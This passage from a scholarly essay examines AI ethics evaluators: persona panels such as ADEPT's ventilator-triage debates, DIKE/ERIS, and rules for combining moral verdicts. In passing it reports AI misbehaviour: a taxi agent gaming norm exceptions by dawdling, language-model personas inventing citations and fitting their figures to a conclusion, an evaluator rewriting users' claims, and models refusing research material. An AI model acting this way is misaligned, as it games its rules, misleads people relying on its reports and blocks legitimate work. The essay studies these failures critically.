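Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on a 10-by-10 grid with two stakeholders and three norms. The taxi quickly learned to avoid violating the norms and still earned close to the maximum reward. Alcaraz supplied both stakeholders' arguments, so the test gives little evidence of whether a real taxi company or police force would accept them.

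He also identified a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which a program exploits exceptions to its norms. For example, a taxi that may speed when its passenger is late might dawdle until the exception applies. Exceptions are laborious to write by hand, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts them from data on behaviour. Such data may show when people break a norm, but not whether they were right to break it.

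*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) notes that argumentation alone can resolve a conflict between norms only by accepting one or the other, and proposes a method that can also modify them. A modified norm might let the speaker report a danger without identifying the user.

In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language models produce the arguments. Each model pursues a different objective for a piece of software, and the system computes grounded and preferred sets from the models' proposals and criticisms. The disputes are about software requirements, such as a safety check that takes longer than the time available, rather than ethics. If language models served as stakeholders' avatars in the same way, stakeholders wouldn't have to anticipate every case, but the models might make arguments that the stakeholders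 would reject.

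## Language-model panels with assigned ethical roles

Jiminy's stakeholders have to write down their norms before the system handles a case. With a language model, a designer can instead describe a role in half a page, such as a Kantian, a nurse or a disability-rights advocate, and the model infers what someone in that role would argue. A panel is several of these personas judging the same case.

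Each persona on a panel has a role description, and all of them share a case file that sets out the facts and usually the options. A short program called an orchestrator runs the discussion. For each turn, it sends the model the persona's description, the case file and what the other personas have written so far, then adds the reply to the record. After one or more rounds, it collects votes or has the model write a synthesis. The same model can play every role, in which case a Kantian persona differs from a nurse persona only in the description in the prompt.

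ADEPT, the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit, is a panel of this kind for medical dilemmas. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, gives every persona a file with the same fields. Shortened, the deontologist's file looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | Morality means acting from duty, on principles that could hold for everyone |
| Core question | Does the action treat everyone with respect, and nobody merely as a means? |
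| Decision criterion | Strict duties override consequences |
| Forbidden move | Justifying harm by its overall benefits |

Other fields set the tone of argument and, for some personas, list texts to draw on. OpenAI's o3 model plays all the roles. Each persona makes an opening statement, writes a rebuttal and casts a secret vote. A neutral summariser then writes a one-page report. The orchestrator saves every prompt and reply, so a reader can follow the whole debate.

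### Thirty-two ventilators

In Zohny's test case, a regional health system in England expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four rules, all of which use the same prognosis score:

1. **Dynamic prognosis:** the patients most likely to survive get the ventilators. Staff reassess everyone after 48 hours and may move a ventilator from a patient who has worsened to someone else.
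2. **Prognosis with a lottery:** patients are ranked by score, and a lottery breaks any tie for the last ventilator. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health workers get an extra ticket.
3. **One-shot allocation:** patients keep their ventilators unless treatment becomes futile.
4. **Essential workers first:** this works like dynamic prognosis, with an extra point for essential workers.

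Zohny ran two debates with six personas each. Four personas took part in both, and he replaced the other two for the second debate.

| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | – |
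| Care ethicist | Lottery | – |
| Deontologist | – | One-shot |
| Legal arbiter | – | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. According to the paper's abstract, the new membership changed the final positions of all four continuing personas, but the vote tables show changes for only three. The advocate made much the same argument each time, that prognosis scores penalise disabled patients and that the lottery was the least damaging of four flawed rules.

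In the first debate, the Catholic bioethicist objected that taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another makes the first patient's death a means to an end. The care ethicist warned that routine withdrawals would leave families and staff in constant dread. The nurse replied that trust also suffers when a patient dies without a ventilator while someone with almost no chance of recovery is using one. In the second debate, the legal arbiter claimed that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to reallocate it. The deontologist rejected the lottery as well, arguing that the extra tickets deny patients equal respect.

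The agreement on the lottery means less than the vote suggests. The lottery affects only patients who tie for the last ventilator, and everyone else is prioritized by prognosis, as under one-shot allocation. The option also doesn't mention withdrawing ventilators, which the other three options all address. The personas took it to rule out withdrawal for another patient's benefit, and nearly all of those who voted for it relied on this reading. They had no way to ask whoever drafted the options what was meant, as a human committee might have done, and a single model supplied the interpretation for every persona. This kind of shared error matters for any panel built on one model.

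### One run of each panel

Zohny ran each panel only once. The temperature was 0.7, so the model's answers varied somewhat at random, and running the first panel again might also have produced different votes.

How surprising it is that three of the four personas changed their votes depends on how often a persona does so when nothing else has changed. If each persona independently had a 20% chance of changing its vote in a rerun of the same panel, three or more would change in about 3% of reruns, and the new members would be a good explanation. If the chance were 50%, three or more would change in 31% of reruns. Without reruns, nobody can tell which chance is closer to the true one. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to judge how consistent the outcomes are.

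The transcripts don't establish why the nurse switched either. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the study, Zohny writes that the nurse switched once the legal adviser had explained the legal consequences of withdrawal. But in the paper, he quotes the nurse as wanting to preserve the "therapeutic bond" and not remove a ventilator that is helping. These sound like the care ethicist's arguments, which the nurse had resisted in the first debate, and the care ethicist was no longer on the panel. The legal adviser may still have caused the switch, but chance explains it about as well.

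A better experiment would run each panel perhaps 20 times and replace one persona at a time. Zohny replaced two at once, so even a reliable difference could have come from adding the deontologist, adding the lawyer or removing either of the personas they replaced. The experiment would also record o3's choice with no persona. Zohny suspects that the lottery may have won twice because the underlying model tends to choose options that seem fair or uncontroversial. If so, that tendency explains some of the agreement between personas.

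### Invented sources and figures

The care ethicist cited "Papadimos et al., 2021" and "Cheung et al., 2020" to support its claims about moral distress and public confidence. Zohny checked the citations and found the attributions inaccurate. In the blog post, he says personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. Other claims were plausible but unverified, such as the disability-rights advocate's statement that researchers had validated the prognosis scores on people without disabilities.

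ADEPT has no fact-checking, and an invented source can influence the vote as much as a real one. The legal arbiter's claim about English law is the most important example, because Zohny thinks it probably helped to sway the nurse and the consequentialist. A reader without legal training can see from the log that the claim mattered but can't tell whether it is true.

The consequentialist's figures are worse because they contradict each other. In the first debate, this persona estimated that dynamic prognosis would produce six to nine more survivors than fixed allocation. In the second, it estimated that the lottery would produce less than 2% fewer direct survivors than dynamic prognosis, a difference of at most about one person among the 58 patients. The case file was the same both times, and the personas treated the lottery as a form of fixed allocation, so the two estimates can't both be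 right. The file contains no survival rates from which to calculate either.

The consequentialist also reversed its weighing of side effects. In the first debate, it argued that the gain from moving ventilators outweighed the psychological harm to staff by about six to one. In the second, it argued that lost trust, lawsuits and staff trauma outweighed the lives saved, and it valued avoiding those harms at about 75 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are). Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient".

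### Does a persona apply its theory?

Consequentialism would justify the switch if the persona had learned that lawsuits and lost trust would do great harm, but nothing in the second case file showed that they would do more harm than before. The persona added up harms and benefits, as the theory requires, but used numbers that fitted whichever option it was defending. This is some evidence that the model can use a theory's vocabulary without applying the theory rigorously.

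The deontologist's results are more mixed. Its role file forbids trading one person's rights for another's gain, so its vote against moving ventilators follows almost directly from the instructions. This shows that o3 can follow a role description, but not that it can reason like Kant. The deontologist's objection to extra lottery tickets is more interesting, because the file doesn't mention lotteries and the objection went against the majority. Yet the deontologist also voted for a rule that ranks patients by prognosis score, which the disability-rights advocate considered discriminatory. A Kantian might well ask why giving some patients extra tickets denies equal respect if ranking patients by score does not.

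The virtue ethicist's change of position is even harder to interpret. In the first debate, it praised the lottery for combining scientific rigour with neighbourly concern. In the second, it preferred one-shot allocation because staff who connect a ventilator enter a "covenant of care" with the patient. A thoughtful human virtue ethicist could defend either view, so an observer can't easily tell whether the change reflects a reconsidered judgement or only different wording.

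Testers could learn more by changing the case than by reading the personas' speeches. If the file stated that dynamic prognosis would save eight more lives without affecting public trust, a consequentialist persona should move towards dynamic prognosis, and the deontologist's position should not change. Giving everyone one ticket in the lottery would remove the deontologist's stated objection to it but make almost no difference to total welfare. If the two personas responded to both changes in the same way, their assigned theories would have little influence on their answers.

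Ethicists could also rate how faithful each persona is to its framework, which Zohny proposes for future work. The MoReBench benchmark comes closer to testing this by scoring models' reasoning within named theories. However, a model that applies a theory well by itself may still drift from it on a panel, when other personas argue against it.

Training a model on ethics is another possible remedy. *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reviewing the ethics of research on human participants. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 41,218 questions and answers that another model had generated from ethics books, papers, regulations and expert statements. Each answer comes with an explanation, but the model that wrote the explanation was given the answer first and instructed not to make this obvious. An automatic filter removed any explanation that gave it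 away. The trained model therefore learned partly from justifications written after the conclusion. It may have far more knowledge of research regulations than a general model does, but its explanations don't necessarily show how it reached a verdict.

### Two opponents

Some panel designs give the personas different jobs instead of an equal vote each. The smallest of these designs has one evaluator and one critic.

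*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) borrows its roles from government. A language model writes the text. A second component, DIKE, named after the Greek goddess of justice, judges the text by the emotions it expresses. DIKE places the text on a seven-step scale, such as one from despair to joy, and an administrator decides which steps are acceptable. If the text falls outside them, DIKE proposes a revision. A third component, ERIS, named after the goddess of discord, argues against DIKE's decision based on the local culture, to try to prevent needless censorship.

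In their debate, the prompt sets how combative both sides should be, starting at 90%. The program divides this number by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals and stops the rebuttals when it falls below 10%, which allows 12 rounds. Then both sides write conciliatory closing remarks. If they still disagree, the case goes to human moderators.

Chang compares this to a negotiation that gradually becomes more cooperative. But negotiators usually soften because they have heard a good argument or got a concession. DIKE and ERIS soften because they are prompted to, so their final agreement is weak evidence that either has answered the other's objections. A tester could run the debate at a constant 90% and see how many of the agreements remain.

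Chang's slides on *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML include a case where the critic, ERIS, proves useful. A user writes that it is normal for men to greet friends and colleagues with a kiss on both cheeks. DIKE flags this as promoting "non-heteronormative behavior". ERIS adds the context that the user is in France, where the greeting is customary, and the system approves the sentence with a note about the culture. The correction is welcome, but it doesn't change DIKE's standard, and the example doesn't explain why the sentence should have been a problem anywhere.

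DIKE's revisions can change a text's claims as well as its tone. One input claims that immigrants are "flooding" into the country and "stealing jobs", and gives a figure of more than 500,000 illegal entries in a year. The revision keeps the figure but says, in a calmer tone, that immigration affects the job market in complex ways and presents "both challenges and opportunities". The original writer said nothing about opportunities. An evaluator that may rewrite as well as block can attribute opinions to people that they did not express, and a check on tone alone would not detect this.

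The experiments tested how well DIKE classifies emotional tone, but not whether arguing with ERIS improves a decision. Chang first planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so he used love letters. GPT-4 rewrote 54 of them in different emotional tones to provide training material. On 24 test letters, DIKE was 11.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 with plain instructions, a difference of about three letters. Chang set the correct answers by averaging the ratings of five students, Gemini and GPT-4 itself. In the slides, he reports that 5% of cases went to a human but does not explain how he arrived at the figure.

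### Advocates and committees

Software teams can also assign a model an ethical role earlier, before a system is built. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a group of models, including an ethics advocate, that drafts ethical requirements for a new product. For a hospital's bed program, one such requirement might be that patients can ask for a human review. On two applications, the group's drafts covered 81.08% of the requirements gathered in 30-minute interviews, compared with 75.0% for a single model. The paper reports that the group also suggested relevant requirements that the interviews had not produced.

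The gain is modest and the test was preliminary. Recall measures how much the system found without penalizing needless suggestions, so a system can improve its score by producing a longer list. A half-hour interview is also a weak standard for comparison. The paper concludes that reliability problems make human oversight necessary. Still, a list that covers four-fifths of what people came up with could be a useful starting point for a meeting, provided that someone looks for what it missed.

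Mirror has the most elaborate roles, because Ding and colleagues modelled it on a real ethics committee. For full reviews, expert agents assess a study along ten ethical dimensions and debate it. Another agent acts as the committee's secretary, and one acts as the principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the study. The output is a written assessment instead of a vote. Minimal-risk studies get a faster review, in which the system checks the application against expert-validated rules and produces a compliance report.

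Ding and colleagues report that Mirror's assessments beat those of strong general-purpose models on quality, consistency and professionalism. That is a reason to prefer Mirror to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that Mirror would agree with a good human committee about which studies should go ahead, since a consistent, professional report can still recommend the wrong thing. The agent that plays the investigator also has only the application to work from. If the application doesn't explain how the researchers will protect patients' records, for example, the agent can only guess, whereas a real investigator could answer the question or fix the protocol.

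EeVA (2026) likewise applies ten ethical frameworks to a case and ends in a written synthesis. A synthesis can preserve reasons that a vote discards, such as the nurse's point about patients who never get a ventilator. It also gives the model that writes it a great deal of influence over which frameworks the reader hears most about. EeVA's designers applied it to three cases, enough to illustrate the method but too few to estimate how often it goes wrong.

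### Advising people or deciding for them

All these panels can produce a recommendation, but the standard for judging a panel depends on who acts on that recommendation. Zohny intends ADEPT for experimenting with moral arguments, not for giving authoritative answers. He measures its success by how varied its reasons are, how easily a reader can trace them, and how sensitive it is to the panel's membership.

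If replacing two personas reverses the panel's decision, using the panel as a gate would be alarming, because a patient's treatment would depend on how somebody chose the personas. The same sensitivity is useful to an ethics committee preparing a policy, because it points to the assumptions that need discussion. Random variation also matters less to the committee, which can run the panel ten times and collect every distinct argument, while a hospital that uses the panel to allocate a bed has to act on one result.

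In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people do the judging. Language models, each assigned values to emphasise, join their discussion and ask questions in simple, friendly language. The designers added pauses before and after each agent's contribution. They tested full discussions with six participants over five sessions, until the participants were satisfied with the structure and the quality of the responses. Their satisfaction doesn't show that anyone judged better afterwards, but a weak question from an agent takes up only a minute of the group's time and doesn't deprive a patient of treatment, such as a ventilator.

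COMPASS, by Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues (2026), coordinates several agents to bring ethics, legal compliance, environmental sustainability and digital sovereignty (control over one's own data and infrastructure) into the decisions of autonomous AI systems. The evaluators' output helps determine what a system does, so a legal precedent invented by an evaluator could affect an action before anyone has read it.

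Rivelli (2025) would not allow that for critical decisions. He borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it, and argues that AI should help only with discovery. In his view, people may use AI to explore the options, but they should entrust a critical process only to a deterministic algorithm that they can inspect and have vetted themselves. The ventilator board has up to three days, so it could follow this advice by using a panel to collect objections, then choosing a rule and giving it to an ordinary program. However, the program would then have all the difficulties of a written code, including patients whom the rule's writers never imagined.

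Even when a panel is designed only to advise, people may let it make the decision. For example, a clinician on a night shift with two minutes to read six fluent arguments may simply take the option with the most votes. A hospital could make this less likely by hiding the vote count and showing the strongest argument on each side. Zohny also suggests letting personas retrieve the documents they cite, so that readers can check whether the sources support the claims.

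## Combining verdicts by votes, weights, vetoes and priorities

The rule for combining evaluators' verdicts sometimes matters more to a system's decision than the verdicts do. Jiminy relies mainly on argument, but most other designs use votes, scores, vetoes or an order of priority.

Suppose the hospital's three evaluators score the options for the free bed from 0 to 10. A higher score is always better, so a 9 for harm means the option is likely to do little harm.

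| Option | Harm | Safety | Fairness | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: highest expected benefit | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| B: lottery | 6 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 4 |
| C: refer to a clinician | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 5 |

Six plausible rules give three different answers:

| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator votes for its top option | A gets two votes, B one | A |
| Borda count: 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second | A 4, B 3, C 2 | A |
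| Highest sum | B 19, A 18, C 17 | B |
| Best worst score | C 5, B 4, A 2 | C |
| Any score below 5 is a veto | Only C is left | C |
| Any score below 3 is a veto, then highest sum | B 19, C 17 | B |

Two evaluators rank A first, so A wins when only rankings count. Adding the scores also takes into account the size of the gaps. The harm and safety evaluators each score A three points above B, but the fairness evaluator scores B seven points above A, so B's total is one point higher than A's. No evaluator ranks C first, but none gives it a very low score.

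None of these rules contains an error, so whoever chooses the rule in effect chooses the option, probably before anyone knows who the patients are. The details of a rule can matter as much as the choice of rule. The Manchester tutorial that Scallan attended also covered approval voting, in which each voter can approve any number of options. With a minimum score of 7 for approval, A wins with two approvals, but if the minimum is 5, C wins with three.

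The sum is also sensitive to small errors. If the safety evaluator gave B a 3 instead of a 4, A and B would tie. A language model's score could easily vary by a point from one run to the next.

### Weights and scales

The plain sum treats the evaluators as equally important. For evaluators that apply whole moral theories, the best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend at book length. It multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory (the probability that the theory is correct) and adds up the results:

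Expected choiceworthiness of a = C₁ × W₁(a) + C₂ × W₂(a) + … + Cₙ × Wₙ(a)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Wᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a according to that theory. The credences add up to 1. The rule is modeled on the standard way of deciding when the facts are uncertain, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability.

The hospital's evaluators could use the same formula, but each weight would represent how important a concern is compared with the others, not the probability that it is the only one that matters. The hospital would therefore set the weights for harm, safety and fairness by policy. Takeshita and colleagues combined their three theory-based models with equal weights because a survey of philosophers had found similar support for consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%). That survey is a reasonable guide to experts'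 credence in each theory, but it doesn't show how a hospital should trade harm against fairness.

Whatever the weights mean, the formula works only if the scores are on a common scale. If the harm evaluator scored from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, its scores would double and A would win instead of B, by 27 points to 25, even though nothing about the patients had changed. Stretching the harm scale by more than a third is enough to make A win.

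In the hospital, somebody can at least decide what a point of harm is worth in points of fairness. How to compare a utilitarian's count of people harmed with a deontologist's measure of wrongdoing is much less clear. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) illustrates this with the runaway vehicle. If diverting it kills one person and doing nothing kills five, the utilitarian scores are −1 and −5. The deontological theory gives −1 for diverting, because it causes a death, and 0 for doing nothing. With equal credence in each theory, diverting has an expected choiceworthiness of −1 and doing nothing −2.5, so the system diverts the vehicle. If a programmer instead scores the deontological wrong as −10, diverting has an expected choiceworthiness of −5.5, and the system lets five people die. Both versions of the deontological theory rank the options the same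 way, and no obvious fact makes −1 or −10 the right number.

One remedy is to divide each evaluator's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread, so that no evaluator gains influence by using bigger numbers. In the hospital, this reduces the influence of the fairness evaluator, whose scores range from 2 to 9, and increases that of the safety evaluator, whose scores range only from 4 to 7. A then wins whether or not the harm scale is doubled. But the fairness evaluator's scores may range widely because the options differ greatly in fairness, in which case the remedy removes that information.

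The scores used to calculate the standard deviation affect how much each evaluator counts. If they come only from the options in the present case, one evaluator's tiny differences between options are scaled up to count as much as another's large ones. Using scores from a representative set of cases would avoid this, but Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and used only the options at hand.

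Designers may also want the weights to depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a robot with little time to forecast consequences should rely less on utilitarian calculations. They adjust the weights separately for each action, since the robot may be able to forecast one well and another badly. This can produce an odd result. In their example, a firefighting robot must choose between two burning rooms. One version of utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another version scores them 4 and 3. Both favour the left room. But the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right:

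- Left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories rank it lower. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the result isn't necessarily a defect. But the choice seems hard to justify. The right room wins only because the theory that gives higher scores to everything has more weight there. If both rooms had the same weights, the left room would win by exactly one point, whatever those weights were.

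### Small credences and huge stakes

Expected choiceworthiness takes account of how much is at stake according to each theory. This can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines the decision because its scores are enormous.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes another fire, in which a robot has time for only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left-hand room, where it can expect to save two people, but its version of deontology imposes a very strong duty to save the person it can see.

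| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against a theory with 99% of the credence. It would still go right if the credence in deontology were only slightly above 1 in 9,000.

Szabo and colleagues proved that a theory with any credence, however small, can dominate expected choiceworthiness if its scores are extreme enough. They tried two replacements from statistics. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each action, up to a chosen share of the credence. If it trims 10% at each end, no group of theories with a combined credence of 10% or less can dominate in this way. The weighted median goes further and uses only the middle score, which rules out fanaticism altogether. Either method would send the robot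 to the left.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the other theories have no effect on the median, however high the stakes are according to them. If there were a 49% chance that an action was an atrocity and a 51% chance that it was slightly better than the alternative, using the median would favor the action. They suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

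A simpler protection is to limit the range of scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, an evaluator with 1% of the weight can move the total by at most 0.1. The limit also contains the damage from a faulty evaluator that returns −10,000. But on a bounded scale, a disaster that kills one patient and one that kills a thousand must both score 0, unless the designers leave hardly any room for ordinary differences.

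### A parliament of theories

Another approach gives up comparing scores and lets the theories bargain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, though he offered this as only "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed it. Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right:

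| View | Credence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates' welfare matters too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animals' welfare matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most credible, she would order the pork pie. But the result of that rule depends on how she counts views. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism would have to act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. If Kira chose the dinner most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, at 50%. This rule ignores how much is at stake on each view. On the human-welfare view, Kira loses only a little pleasure if she doesn't get the pie, while on other views, ordering it is a serious wrong.

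In the parliament, the delegates first negotiate by trading votes on one issue for votes on another or agreeing to support a compromise. Then each casts one vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result and that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to bargain with a small minority, to keep options it finds terrible out of the lottery. Newberry and Ord think that Kira's delegates would probably settle on the curry, because few would choose it first but none would strongly object.

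The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates never find out, because the delegates are imaginary. A real lottery would be dangerous in a machine that makes many decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case where a theory with 0.1% credence favours an action that is disastrous according to the others. If the machine picked a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to credence, that theory would have about a 63% chance of being picked at least once in a thousand decisions.

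The parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory doesn't get more delegates when the stakes are higher under that theory. Dividing a theory into several versions doesn't give it more delegates either. A language-model panel with one vote per persona lacks this second protection, since adding a second Kantian doubles the Kantian vote.

It is much harder to say what the delegates would agree on. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament is a family of proposals and that the details of Kira's case don't determine a formal answer. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses formal bargaining theory to study the idea. Another problem is how many decisions each session should cover. If the delegates treat each decision separately, they can't concede a trivial matter in return for an important one, and they may end up with a series of choices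 that is worse than another series according to every theory. Negotiating over all of Kira's future choices at once would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out the result.

### Voting budgets and normalised scores

Ecoffet and Lehman developed two voting methods for reinforcement learning from the idea that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. In the first, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has the same budget for a whole series of decisions, and at every step it can spend part of that budget on votes for or against each action. The system multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and carries out the action with the highest total. The programs learn how to spend their budgets in competition with one another.

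They tested this on grid versions of the runaway vehicle problem, with between one and ten people on the main track. When each run contained a single decision, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were in danger. Saving votes had no benefit, so both programs cast all of theirs for the action they rated highest. When a second dilemma followed and the programs had no advance information about how many people it would involve, they saved some votes if few people were in danger in the first.

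Another version added a compromise:

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert, killing two | Do nothing, killing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is 10, diverting is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and avoids what is worst by deontological standards. Yet Nash voting practically never chose diverting. It selected the best action under whichever theory had slightly more credence, with no concession to the other theory.

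Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each theory's vote directly from its scores:

Total vote for a = sum over theories of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Qᵢ(a) is the expected total choiceworthiness, under theory i, of taking action a and then following the agent's usual policy. μᵢ is the theory's average score for the available actions. σᵢ is the typical spread of its scores over all the situations the agent meets, not just the current one, so a theory still has more influence when more than usual is at stake. In the experiments, the agent diverted under variance voting when the credences were fairly close, and making the deontological scores ten times larger did not change the results.

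It had a different weakness, which was sensitivity to options the agent never chose. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, scored −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the vehicle to doing nothing. A simplified calculation with one decision per run shows why. With ten people on the track and equal credences, the utilitarian vote for diverting is about 3.5 and the deontological vote against it is 2, so the agent diverts. The doomsday option spreads the utilitarian scores so widely that the gap between one death and ten becomes tiny by comparison. The vote for diverting shrinks to about 0.06 and the vote against it to about 0.22, so the agent does nothing.

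Nash voting didn't have this problem. The experiments show how the methods can fail, but they give little evidence of how often they would fail in practice, because the designers wrote all the scores themselves and trained each variant only once.

### What Arrow's theorem covers

Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It applies to rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return one ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to cover all the options and be transitive, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X must be above Z. With two or more voters (but not infinitely many) and at least three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

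- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Pareto:** if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no voter's preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others think.

The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the hospital's proposer adds two pointless options, leaving the bed empty until tonight (D) and leaving it empty until tomorrow (E). The harm and safety evaluators rank both at the bottom. The fairness evaluator ranks them below B and C but above A, because an empty bed treats everyone alike. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points and a last place 0. B now wins with 9 points, while A and C have 8 each. A proposer could change the winner by adding options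 that nobody wants.

Comparing the options two at a time by majority vote satisfies Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, but the result may not be transitive. If three evaluators rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical problem for their parliament. No cycle arises with the hospital's actual scores, where A beats both other options. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule meeting the three conditions gives an intransitive result for some combinations of rankings, but not necessarily all.

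Several kinds of rule fall outside the theorem:

- A rule that adds up scores uses more than rankings. If the scores are comparable and stay the same when new options appear, the sum meets Pareto and independence without a dictator. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that scores don't help if nobody can compare them between voters, so this way out depends on the common scale that moral theories seem to lack.
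- A gate that only allows or blocks one action has two options, and majority voting works for two.
- A lottery returns chances instead of a ranking.
- If the rankings always follow a simple pattern, for instance because every evaluator places the options along the same line from cautious to bold and prefers those closer to its own ideal, majority voting avoids cycles.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore claim too much when they write that the theorem applies to any deterministic voting system. It does apply to panels that only rank their options, which is all that ordinary votes and the Borda count require.

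### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A gate with only two options can still run into trouble if the evaluators vote on reasons as well. Suppose the rule is to block an action if the harm is serious and the person affected has not consented to it. Three evaluators judge one case:

| | Is the harm serious? | Is it unconsented? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
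| Second evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Third evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator applies the rule correctly, and two out of three affirm each condition. Under the rule, the gate should therefore block the action, but a majority votes against blocking, a conflict known as the discursive dilemma. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it, because the evaluators judge connected statements instead of ranking options, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a related impossibility result for such judgements in 2002.

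The designers have to decide whether the gate counts votes on the conditions or on the conclusion. If it counts votes on the conditions and then applies the rule, it blocks the action and can give reasons that a majority supports. If it counts votes on the conclusion, it allows the action, but the record will show majorities for both conditions that should have stopped it. A patient who later complained would find that record hard to understand.

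The two methods also have different error rates. Suppose each evaluator judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. When an action should be blocked, voting on the conditions fails to block it about 20% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 30%. When the harm is serious but the person has consented, voting on the conditions wrongly blocks the action 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 7%. This favours voting on the conditions where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Designers can also avoid the dilemma by giving each condition to a single evaluator, but then no other evaluator checks its answer.

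### Vetoes and strict priorities

The main argument for a veto is that some wrongs should be ruled out whatever the benefit. A hospital may hold, for example, that no gain in expected benefit justifies refusing a patient because of her ethnicity. A veto can guarantee this but a sum can't, because a large enough benefit will outweigh any fixed penalty. A veto also needs no common scale, since each evaluator compares an option only with its own threshold. Vetoes are also easy to explain, as in the governor's report that a cemetery prevented an attack.

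But the threshold can be just as arbitrary as a weight. Vetoing any option that scores below 3 removes only A, and B then has the highest total. Raising the threshold to 5 leaves only C, whose harm score is exactly 5. A threshold of 6 rules out every option. The usual fallback is to refer the case to a person, but here that is option C, which the harm evaluator has vetoed.

A veto also gives an evaluator the same power no matter how little credence or evidence supports it. Szabo and colleagues proved that choosing the option whose lowest score is highest is as open to fanaticism as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because one sufficiently pessimistic theory can control the result. A veto creates a similar danger, since an evaluator that gives every option a low score will block them all. Each additional veto also adds a chance of false alarms. These are reasons to reserve vetoes for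 narrow, testable grounds, such as a ban on using ethnicity, and not to give one to an evaluator with a brief as broad as "fairness".

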